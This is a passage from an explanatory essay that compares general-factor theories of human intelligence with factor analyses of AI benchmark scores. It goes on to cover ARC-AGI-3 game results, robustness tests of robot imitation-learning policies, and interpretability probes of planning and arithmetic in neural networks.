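
Different batteries produce nearly the same general factor, as defenders of *g* can point out. In a study Krakauer cites, the factors from separate batteries correlated at more than 0.95. But Thomson's model predicts this too. If two batteries each contain *m* of his tests, their total scores correlate at about *m*/(*m* + 1.5), which is 0.87 for 10 tests and 0.95 for 30. A single real capacity behind tests that correlate at 0.40 would give the same figures.

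Neither the effects of practice nor those of brain damage can establish whether ability is one thing or many. If training raised each of a test's 400 abilities by one point, the score on that test would rise by 400, and the score on another test that shares about 160 of those abilities would rise by about 160. A robot that folds towels better after practising on shirts may have improved a general ability, or only the grips that both jobs require.

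Two later theories explain the correlations differently. According to mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities start out unrelated but help one another develop. A child with a larger vocabulary, for example, can follow more of what the mathematics teacher explains. Suppose two abilities settle at the levels

*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *cx*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *cx*₁,

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the levels they would reach alone and *c* is the strength of the help. If *K*₁ and *K*₂ are unrelated and vary equally between people, *x*₁ and *x*₂ correlate at 2*c*/(1 + *c*²). Even a fairly weak influence of *c* = 0.2 produces a correlation of 0.38.

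According to process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, every test requires some specialised processes and some general ones, such as keeping instructions in mind or ignoring distractions. A weakness in one of the general processes limits people's performance on every test that needs it, however good their specialised processes are. This theory comes closest to describing a core in the sense of a shared process, but it includes several general processes, and none is used in every task.

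### The same statistics for AI models

Researchers have repeated these analyses on AI models instead of people, using benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) instead of mental tests. The research organisation Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings. Benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated nearly as strongly (0.68) as those in the same category (0.79). These results are evidence against what *AI Cartography* (2026) calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards, that each benchmark measures an ability unrelated to the rest.

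Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* extracts the components of benchmark scores. All the main benchmarks have positive and fairly similar weights on the first component. The second is only just distinguishable from noise. Models score highly on it if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

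Three analyses from 2026 found an even more dominant first dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used ten well-known benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* tested creative work in six areas. Krakauer used five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

| Analysis | Models | Variance on the first dimension | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
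| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | About 50% | "Claudiness" |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 75% | None needed |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 81.5% | None extracted |
| Krakauer | 19 | 90% | Reasoning versus execution |

The percentages depend heavily on the choice of tests. A second dimension is less likely to show up in five written exams than in a collection that also includes video and computer use. The number of factors also varies between analyses. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions two from 2023, one that found three factors in language models and another that found only one.

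*AGC-Bench* finds that its creativity factor remains after controlling for each model's accuracy on letter-string analogies, a test of reasoning, and concludes that the factor is distinct from reasoning. The factor could still reflect general capability, because a larger or better-trained model might improve in all six creative areas for reasons that an analogy test doesn't capture.

Krakauer's second dimension separates difficult mathematics and science from school arithmetic and short programming tasks. After he removed the first component, the general factor, the two difficult benchmarks correlated with each other at +0.59 and the two easier ones at +0.53, while school arithmetic and difficult science correlated at −0.80. He interprets the mostly negative correlations between benchmarks as evidence of specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden.

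Much of this follows from the arithmetic, however. Once we subtract a model's overall level, a score above that level on one test must be balanced by scores below it on others. With five equally weighted tests, the remaining correlations average about −0.25 whatever the tests measure, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. Which benchmarks pair up is more informative than the negative correlations themselves, but the pairing is based on only 19 models.

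Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. On four of the benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent over the next six months, and 64 per cent after models that reason at length arrived in September 2024. The last figure comes from only four models, which can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component had to explain at least a third of the variance. Models released close together also differ less in overall ability, which alone lowers the first component's share. When Krakauer analysed all the periods together, the first component still explained 93 per cent.

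### Budgets and release dates

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want models that can do everything. Yudkowsky's forecast resembles the deep world and Hanson's the contingent one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both, but Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

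Robots provide a simple example of a contingent world. A company with a large budget buys better grippers, better wheels and better cameras. Its robots then beat cheaper ones at stacking, driving and sorting, although the gripper and the wheels have nothing in common. If *B* is the variance in scores that comes from the budget and *S* is the variance specific to each task, two tasks correlate at

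*r* = *B*/(*B* + *S*).

If budget accounts for three times as much of the variance in scores as everything else, the correlation between scores on different tasks is 0.75, about what Epoch AI found for language models. Among robots that cost the same to build, the correlation would be zero.

For language models, the equivalents of the budget include computing power, training data and release date. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. Krakauer adds that developers train on overlapping text from the internet and tune their models to well-known benchmarks. People who take IQ tests were not designed by someone who had studied the questions.

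Krakauer tried to correct for time by removing the upward trend from each benchmark. Release date explained between 47 and 72 per cent of the variation in individual scores, but the first component still accounted for 77 per cent of what was left, so progress over time doesn't fully explain why scores rise and fall together. The adjustment doesn't rule out a contingent world, because models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and cost.

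### Games without instructions

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark they haven't seen in training, to find out whether general capability extends to it. Such a test would also fit LeCun's view, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, that people show real intelligence when they solve new problems without prior training.

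The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 with a similar aim. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, identify a goal and plan how to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the earlier ones taught.

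The designers guarded against narrow tricks. They ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, to make sure that luck couldn't beat any level after the first. They also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. A player who had memorised a rule for each known game would therefore have little to use in a new one.

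*Schema* (2026) describes scoring that compares the player's number of actions with that of people seeing the game for the first time. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as those people gets about a quarter of the credit for a level, and one that needs ten times as many gets about 1 per cent. An earlier preview ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game of the preview. Lengthy trial and error was a reasonable strategy there but earns almost nothing under the new rules.

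People can solve all the games. In March 2026 the leading AI models scored below 1 per cent on them, although they did very well on most other benchmarks. Their scores rose quickly over the following months.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | Under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

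ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the other setup preserves its earlier reasoning from move to move and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the official leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning.

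OpenAI changed the memory available to the model without changing the model itself, so the low scores had partly measured forgetting. Poor perception may also lower scores. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on these games depends on perception rather than planning. So, as with the tests for goals, failure is weak evidence that a model can't plan.

### What a high score shows

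A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence for a core in the sense of breadth, because the games differ from one another and the model has to learn each one as it plays. It is less clear how much breadth a high score shows. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the research group Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, using a system that runs offline. The competition used different games, so its scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's. But a system entered in a puzzle-game contest can evidently do well without being good at anything else.

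GPT-6.2 Astra has a much wider range, but its abilities are still uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict this sort of strangeness.

Some evidence also supports the general method. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning its moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, which would be hard without predicting the results of most actions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued for such symbolic models for years, welcomed the result. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and that OpenAI has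 revealed little about how the system works.

A model may write rules in its notes without using them. An experimenter could test whether it uses them by changing one entry, such as the length of a moving part, and checking whether the model's next moves go wrong in the way the false entry implies.

Developers may also have trained their models on large numbers of similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of its benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the correct colour for each number in a puzzle without being told the code. The foundation keeps most of the new games private and tries to make them unlike the public ones. Still, a model could learn useful habits for exploring new games by practising on thousands of games its developers made. If so, the rapid rise from March to November would fit Epoch AI's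 contingent world quite well.

The scores can't show whether the ability comes from a distinct component or from a process that all tasks share. Two models could play every game identically even if one used a single planner and the other drew on a different set of small abilities for each, much as Thomson's tests do. Researchers would have to disable parts of each network to tell the models apart.

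The games also don't test whether a robot can respond in time. The designers made them turn-based to test reasoning rather than reflexes, so nothing on the grid moves until the player acts. A model can therefore think for any length of time between moves, but a robot that has knocked a cup off the table has only a moment to catch it.

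## Robots that learn from demonstrations, tested under changed conditions

A robot that has to catch a falling cup needs a policy that turns camera images into movement almost at once. Engineers now often train such policies by imitation learning, which uses demonstrations instead of hand-written rules. A person steers the robot's arm by remote control, or wears trackers so that the arm can copy their movements, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and motor commands. A network then learns to predict the next stretch of commands from the images just before it.

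Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a policy of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. Training adjusts the network to maximise

E[log π(*a*ₜ, …, *a*ₜ₊ₕ | *o*, *C*)],

where *o* is what the robot has recently sensed, *C* is the instruction, and the *a*'s are the commands that the demonstrator gave next. Each prediction covers 50 commands, or one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them and then predicts again.

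This formula rewards a robot for matching the demonstrator, not for succeeding at the task. Matching is hard because people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach round the left of a vase and half round the right, a network that learns the average movement will hit the vase. A diffusion policy avoids this by starting from random commands and removing the randomness in small steps, guided by the camera image, until it reaches one plausible movement.

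A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes a written instruction. Its builders start with a network trained on pictures and text, which can already connect the word "mug" with the look of a mug. They then train it on robot recordings. In π0.7, a network of this kind with four billion parameters processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller one with 860 million produces the movements.

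Success in familiar scenes is weak evidence of what such a policy has learned. Suppose a robot learns from 50 demonstrations of picking up a soup can that always stands in nearly the same place. Like the robot that had seen only red cups, it could learn either "reach for the can" or "reach for that place". Both rules succeed if the can is in its usual place during the test.

### A policy that replays its nearest memory

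Diffusion policies typically have more than 100 million parameters but learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations. They work best when engineers train them to fit those demonstrations so closely that a network would normally do worse on new cases. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests this is because the policy finds the training image most like the current one and replays the movement that followed it.

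They trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using one demonstration for each of 30 positions. The positions were evenly spaced across a table, except for an empty square in the middle. The researchers then placed the cup between the trained positions, moved it slowly across the empty square, moved it out of the fixed camera's view, and added distractions. If the policy worked out its movements, a cup between two trained positions should produce a path between the two demonstrated ones. They measured this with

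*S* = 1 − *d*₁/*d*₁₂,

where *d*₁ is the average distance from the robot's path to the nearest demonstrated path, and *d*₁₂ is the distance from that demonstrated path to the next nearest. If the two demonstrated paths are 4 centimetres apart, a path halfway between them scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A path 1 millimetre from the nearest one scores 0.975.

In every condition, the policy almost exactly reproduced one of the demonstrated paths, even when the researchers replaced the fixed camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog. With unfamiliar images, it tended to repeat the same one or two of these paths.

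The best evidence that the policy does not compute its movements comes from the cups placed between trained positions, although the cat and the dog are the most striking part of the experiment. No demonstrator had shown the policy how to stop, so even a policy that computes its movements might do something familiar when one camera shows a cat or a dog. Such a policy would not have that reason to follow the path for a neighbouring position when the cup is in plain view.

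He and colleagues also built an explicit version of the supposed lookup table. A small network converts each recorded moment, including both camera views, into a short code. When the robot runs, the program finds the stored code most similar to the current one and replays the recorded movement from that point. If the best match is poor, it reports that the situation is unfamiliar. They compared this table with the diffusion policy and with a simpler table that matches images pixel by pixel, all with the cups in the trained positions.

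| Method | Found the right recording | Completed the grasp | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-by-pixel table | 100% | 63.3% | 0.09 seconds |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 100% | 2.65 seconds |
| Table with learned codes | 100% | 100% | 0.009 seconds |

The table with learned codes resembles a small, working version of Block's conversation machine. It doesn't grow impossibly large because it needs only a recording that is close enough, not an entry for every image, and it can use a new image after each stretch of movement. Much of its ability therefore depends on how closeness is measured. The pixel-by-pixel table contained the same recordings but completed fewer than two thirds of the grasps.

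These results support the sufficiency claim for one easy task. They don't show that every learned policy is a lookup table, and He and colleagues state that they tested only small datasets. In a separate demonstration, they trained a large diffusion network on points from the outline of a star. It could only reproduce the points when given 20 of them, but it filled in the whole outline when given 100,000. The same kind of network may therefore memorise or generalise depending on how much data it is trained on, although He and colleagues thought in 2025 that robot policies didn't yet generalise in this way.

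### Moving the salad dressing

Many researchers test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated household tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each. The tests repeat the training tasks with barely visible changes in the objects' positions. By 2025 leading models were succeeding more than 90 per cent of the time.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, changed these tests in five ways:

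- the colour, texture or size of objects
- the positions of objects
- the wording of the instruction
- the task itself, such as which object to pick up
- the surroundings

The tests covered OpenVLA, an open model, and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5. Success rates stayed high when only the objects' appearance or the wording of the instructions changed, but fell to almost zero when objects moved or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5, which succeeded 38 per cent of the time on one of the four groups of tasks after objects had moved. The other two models scored zero on that group.

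In one run, a robot told to put the salad dressing in the basket reached for a can of alphabet soup that the researchers had put in the bottle's place. When they removed the bottle and put nothing there, the robot closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it picked up the salad dressing as usual. A model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it failed when told to do both in one instruction.

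The robot that grasped at air behaved like the well-trained rats that ran past their food into the end wall of a shortened maze. It made a movement that no longer achieved anything, so it did poorly on the test of whether an action depends on its consequences.

The near-zero scores on changed tasks are less reliable. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that the benchmark's software takes the instruction from a file name, which doesn't change when the task does. Some robots may therefore have received the old instruction while the program checked for the new goal, so a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed. In an independent test that Singh and Kanjilal cite, π0.5 succeeded on changed tasks 4 per cent of the time with the old instruction and 26 per cent with the new one. Even the higher rate is far below its success rate on the original tasks. The problem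 doesn't affect the results for moved objects.

### Policies that ignore the instruction

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models while varying the camera, the arm's starting position, the lighting and other conditions. The results for four of the models, given here as percentages of successful runs, show the range.

| Model | Original tests | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved |
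|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 |

Moving the camera or the arm often cut success from about 95 per cent to below 30 per cent. This is weaker evidence that the models lack a planner than their grasping at air, because a robot with a planner would also fail if it misjudged distances from the new angle. Models with a second camera on the wrist generally performed better. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera, three of these models still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of runs.

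Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm to most models. To test whether this was because the models understood language well, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction. On the group of tasks that involve picking up different objects, OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well without it. The researchers then kept the scene the same but changed the target object in the instruction, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the robots tended to pick up the original object.

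The training data explain this. If a certain arrangement of groceries always comes with the instruction "pick up the soup", the picture alone identifies the task, so a policy that ignores the words fits the data as well as one that uses them. However, OpenVLA-OFT got much worse without instructions on longer tasks, where Fei and colleagues think it depends more on their guidance.

Changing the target is close to a devaluation test, since the robot still fetches the soup when it is no longer wanted. But the robot may never have learned to use the instruction, so the failure shows only that this policy doesn't respond to the outcome named in the instruction.

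### Separating objects from their places

Singh and Kanjilal attribute these failures to the data rather than the size of the models. Each LIBERO task has 50 demonstrations in almost the same layout, so each object always appears in about the same place. They broke this link between object and position by generating new demonstrations from the old ones.

1. Cut each demonstration into phases, such as approaching, grasping and placing, and assign each phase to the object it concerns.
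2. Put the objects and furniture in new places, usually at random, and turn them.
3. Move and turn the recorded path of the gripper together with the object.
4. Run the result in the simulator and keep it only if the task succeeds.

In step 3, the gripper's new position and orientation at time *t* are

*T*′ₑ,ₜ = *T*′ₒ *T*ₒ⁻¹ *T*ₑ,ₜ,

where *T*ₑ,ₜ is the gripper's original pose, *T*ₒ is the object's old pose and *T*′ₒ its new one. If the gripper was 10 centimetres above a bottle and the bottle moves 20 centimetres to the left, the gripper's path moves 20 centimetres to the left too. This produced 132,610 training runs from about 6,500 human ones. Singh and Kanjilal also moved tasks to other rooms and tables, and had a language model write 20 paraphrases of each instruction.

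They also changed the policy's input. A separate network lists the objects in view and their positions, typically accurate to within 3 millimetres. The policy receives this list along with compact summaries of the camera images and the instruction.

The table gives average success rates on LIBERO-PRO.

| Model | Parameters | Changed appearance or wording | Changed positions or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
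| OpenVLA | 7.5 billion | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| π0 | 3.3 billion | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| π0.5 | 3.3 billion | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| RageVLA | 0.21 billion | 0.83 | 0.55 |

Across all the tests, including those with changed surroundings, RageVLA scored 0.72 and π0.5 scored 0.53. A version of RageVLA with a movement-producing part about three times the size scored 0.73. On changed tasks, the fairer comparison uses the independent test of π0.5 with the correct instructions, which gives 0.52 against 0.26. π0.5 was slightly ahead on two of the four groups of tasks.

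Another experiment tested the effect of moving the target object. When it was moved 28 centimetres along one side of the table, RageVLA still succeeded in 86.5 per cent of runs and π0.5 in 10.5 per cent. When it was moved the same distance along the other side, RageVLA succeeded in 49.5 per cent and π0.5 in 7 per cent. In a tenth of those runs the basket was no longer on the table, so no policy could have succeeded.

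Singh and Kanjilal also changed the policy's inputs while it ran, giving each object on the list the position of another object but leaving the camera images correct. In LIBERO's original layouts, where replaying a memorised path would have worked, success fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent. The robot was therefore using the positions on the list. When they removed the list, success stayed at 96.5 per cent in the original layouts but fell to 69 per cent when objects had swapped places. The policy evidently had other ways to locate its target, which were good enough in familiar layouts.

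None of this shows that RageVLA plans. Its training runs are old recordings, shifted and turned to match the object. A policy could fit them by storing a movement for each kind of object and replaying it relative to the object's current position. That would still be a lookup table, with positions measured from the bottle instead of from the corner of the desk. Such a rule covers countless layouts, just as the gaze heuristic covers countless trajectories of a ball. The shuffled list shows that the robot's movements depend on where objects seem to be, but it doesn't show that they depend on what the robot predicts will happen.

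Singh and Kanjilal introduced the new data and the list of objects together, so their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement. They ran all their tests in simulation, and they don't claim that the policy handles goals unlike those in its training.

### Whether the policy has to predict the future

Some researchers think the problem is training by imitation alone, and that a policy should also learn to predict what will happen next. World-action models do this by learning to generate future camera images as well as movements. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* whether the images or the prediction helps.

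They trained what they call Just Action Models. Another network, whose weights don't change, converts each recorded future image into a set of numbers. During training, an extra component has to predict those numbers from the policy's internal representation of the present. The total error that training reduces is

*L* = *L*(actions) + λ*L*(foresight),

where λ sets how much the prediction counts. After training, the researchers throw the extra component away. The finished robot looks at the present and moves without generating any picture of the future.

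They compared this with two alternatives, using the same policy design within each row. The figures are percentages of successful runs on 1,506 altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus.

| Network the policy is built on | Actions only | Actions and future images | Actions and foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan, a video generator | 45.6 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Ovis-U1, an image generator | 61.4 | 65.3 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, a vision-language model | 77.0 | – | 81.1 |

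Learning about the future helped in every case, and generating images was unnecessary. To check that the future mattered, Yu and colleagues had some policies predict an encoding of the present image instead. Ovis-U1 scored 69.7 per cent this way, so nearly half of its improvement over learning actions alone didn't come from predicting the future. Wan, with targets from the same pretrained network, scored 44.6 per cent when predicting the present and 55.6 per cent when predicting the future.

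On the unaltered LIBERO tests, the Ovis-U1 policy scored 90.2 per cent with actions alone and 96.8 per cent with foresight. The gain from foresight was almost three times as large on the altered tasks, so testing only in familiar scenes would again have understated its benefit.

A policy can therefore benefit from having learned to predict the future without predicting it while acting. But this training doesn't produce a full world model in the sense set out earlier, because it teaches the policy to anticipate what the camera showed after the demonstrator's movement, not what would have happened after a different one. A planner choosing between pushing a drawer and pulling it needs predictions for both. In one example, Yu and colleagues could recover the coming change in the scene more clearly from the policy's internal representations after foresight training, but testing whether a network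 uses such information requires altering its internal representations.

### New homes and untrained tasks

In 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though not always on the first try. The version of π0.5 that did badly on LIBERO-PRO had been trained further on LIBERO's repetitive demonstrations, so the same design can look flexible or rigid depending on its training data.

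By 2026 robots were doing much better in unfamiliar homes. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports tests of Helix 2.5, a model from the robotics company Figure, in 30 homes that its humanoid robots had never entered. The robots completed 56 per cent of the trials, which involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) gives the count as 237 of 420. A model that had not first been trained on Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour completed 9 per cent.

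According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. The two models had the same design and the same recordings of the three chores, so the difference in their results comes from the recordings of people. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new, but the robots had practised all three chores elsewhere. The result is good evidence that a learned skill can transfer to new places, but weak evidence on whether the robot could work out a chore that nobody had shown it.

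Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, where it followed sequences of three to six instructions much more reliably than π0.5. They also gave it instructions that contradicted its training recordings, in which robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub, π0.7 did far better than earlier models. The models in LIBERO-Plus failed a similar test when the target changed from soup to tomato sauce.

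π0.7 needed a second network for a similar task, moving food from the microwave to the fridge when the recordings only showed the reverse. This network generates a picture of what the cameras should show once the next step is complete, and the policy moves the arm to bring the scene closer to the picture. The system replaces the picture at least every four seconds or so. The picture represents a state that the robot should bring about, and Alexander's robot has no such representation. But the network only generates a picture for the step that the instruction names, rather than predicting the results of several possible steps and picking the best.

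The most impressive result was π0.7 folding shirts with a pair of industrial arms that had never folded laundry in its training data. The recordings of folding came from smaller, lighter arms, whose operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the larger arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits those arms better. It succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten expert operators who also knew the smaller arms but had never folded a shirt with the larger ones.

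This can't be a replay of the recorded folding, because the movement was different. The policy may still have combined what it had learned about handling shirts with what it had learned separately about how those larger arms usually pick things up. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes such results as the first signs of recombining skills to solve new problems. The model could also press the plunger of a French press, wipe headphones and spin a desk fan, although the company had collected no robot data for these tasks.

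Ai and colleagues write that simply asking π0.7 to do one longer task, cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, would not work. The robot could do it when a person gave one step at a time, such as opening the fryer and then picking up the potato. They then used the person's instructions to train another policy to issue the steps, and the robot performed about as well without the person.

### Telling a core from a larger set of rules

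Better data clearly produce more flexible robots. To test whether variety matters or only quantity, Ai and colleagues retrained π0.7 twice, once without the most varied fifth of its robot data and once without a random fifth. The version without the varied data did much worse on short tasks it had not been trained on. Variety therefore matters, not just quantity, but it could benefit either a core of intelligence or a large set of flexible rules.

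Singh and Kanjilal's result also doesn't support the removal claim, because they trained a new policy on data that never encouraged the bad habit. They didn't disable the habit in an existing policy and find a better policy underneath. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, interfered with rats that already had a habit. The equivalent for a robot would be to take a version of π0.5 with LIBERO habits, disable whatever produces them without further training, and see whether it starts reaching for the bottle wherever the bottle stands.

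Some tests can distinguish memorising tasks from learning rules that a robot can combine. Suppose a robot must learn 20 actions on 50 objects, and all 1,000 combinations are physically possible. A table of complete tasks needs 1,000 entries, while a policy that learns actions and objects separately has only 70 things to learn. Engineers could train the robot on 300 combinations that include every action and every object, then test it on the other 700. If it did as well on those as on the 300, a table of complete tasks couldn't explain the result. π0.7's performance with the French press and the headphones suggests that it would do fairly well, but Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the breadth of their training data makes it hard to measure how new an instruction is.

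Even if the robot succeeded on all 700 combinations, we would not know whether it chooses actions by predicting their outcomes. It could have one rule for "wipe" and another for "headphones", and combine them without predicting anything. To find out, an engineer could adapt the test with the broken dishwasher by asking the robot for a hot sweet potato, telling it that the air fryer is broken, and leaving a working oven beside the air fryer. The training data should not include any examples of the robot switching from one appliance to the other.

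The engineer should also run the test with an instruction to use the oven. If the robot still fails, the problem may be its grip or its vision. If it succeeds, but keeps loading the broken fryer when told only that the fryer is broken, it has the skills but no mechanism for choosing among them by their results. The sweet potato experiment points towards this second outcome for π0.7, since a person had to supply the steps. The policy trained on those steps might only have memorised their order, which the engineer could test by starting the task with the fryer already open and last night's chips still inside.

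## Heuristics and planning found inside trained networks

The air-fryer test shows whether the robot switches to the oven, but not how. Its network could be predicting what each appliance will do, or it could have a separate rule for every kind of breakdown. To find out which, someone has to interfere with the network itself, as Smith and colleagues did with their rats. Researchers have mostly tried this on networks that play games or produce text, which they can run thousands of times on inputs they control exactly.

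A network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it, and the last list determines the output. A neuron is one position in such a list.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small separate model trained to predict something from a network's activations, such as which way a game-playing network will move. The usual kind scores each possible answer by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding the results. Suppose two activations are 2 and 1, the weights for "left" are 1 and −1, and the weights for "right" are −1 and 1. "Left" scores 2 − 1 = 1 and "right" scores −2 + 1 = −1, so the probe predicts "left". The probe might be computing the answer itself instead of finding it in the activations, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights.

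A probe's accuracy doesn't prove that the network uses the information the probe reads. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained probes on a network that plays a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. One probe predicted the player's future steps fairly well, scoring 72 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. But when they changed the activations so that the probe read a different direction, the player moved that way only 7 per cent of the time. The same kind of change, made using a probe for the boxes' future movements, worked 49 per cent of the time.

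Ablation disables part of a network by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Patching replaces them with activations recorded while the network processed a different input. Steering adds chosen numbers to the network's activations. In the example above, adding the weights for "right" changes the activations to 1 and 2, so the probe now reads "right". If the network then goes right, the information affects its behaviour. As a control, researchers disturb another part by a similar amount.

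### Subtraction by overlapping rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models solve arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They used patching to find the parts of their main model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, that matter for these problems. Those parts accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on them. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent of that layer's total, were enough to do the arithmetic.

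Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of the numbers in that range. This neuron can't pick out 158 by itself. To see how several such neurons together could, we can add two invented ones and let each neuron give one point to every answer it favours.

| Rule | Answers it favours for 226 − 68 |
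|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 (real) | 150 to 180 |
| A number ending in 6 minus a number ending in 8 (invented) | 148, 158, 168 and others ending in 8 |
| About 230 minus about 70 (invented) | 140 to 165 |

The number 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two, so the model outputs 158 even though no rule has done the subtraction. If the second neuron does not respond, 158 ties with fifteen other numbers.

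Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of pattern. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, they disabled 25 neurons per layer whose patterns fit the sum being tested, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Accuracy fell this way at every stage of training they tested, so the model had not replaced an earlier method with these heuristics.

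The result supports the sufficiency claim for small sums, and the ablation revealed no subtraction procedure underneath the rules. But the ablation alone is weak evidence against such a procedure, because a procedure that delivered its answers through the same neurons would also have failed. Narrow parts can also make up a general procedure. A calculator chip adds with thousands of gates, each of which responds to a few digits, and someone who examined them one at a time might miss that a short recipe specifies them all and extends to numbers of any length. The neurons' patterns have gaps, and the model gets some sums wrong, which suggests that no such recipe specifies the neurons' behaviour.

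Llama 3 reads each number up to 1,000 as a single symbol. Nikankin and colleagues note that models reading one digit at a time may work differently.

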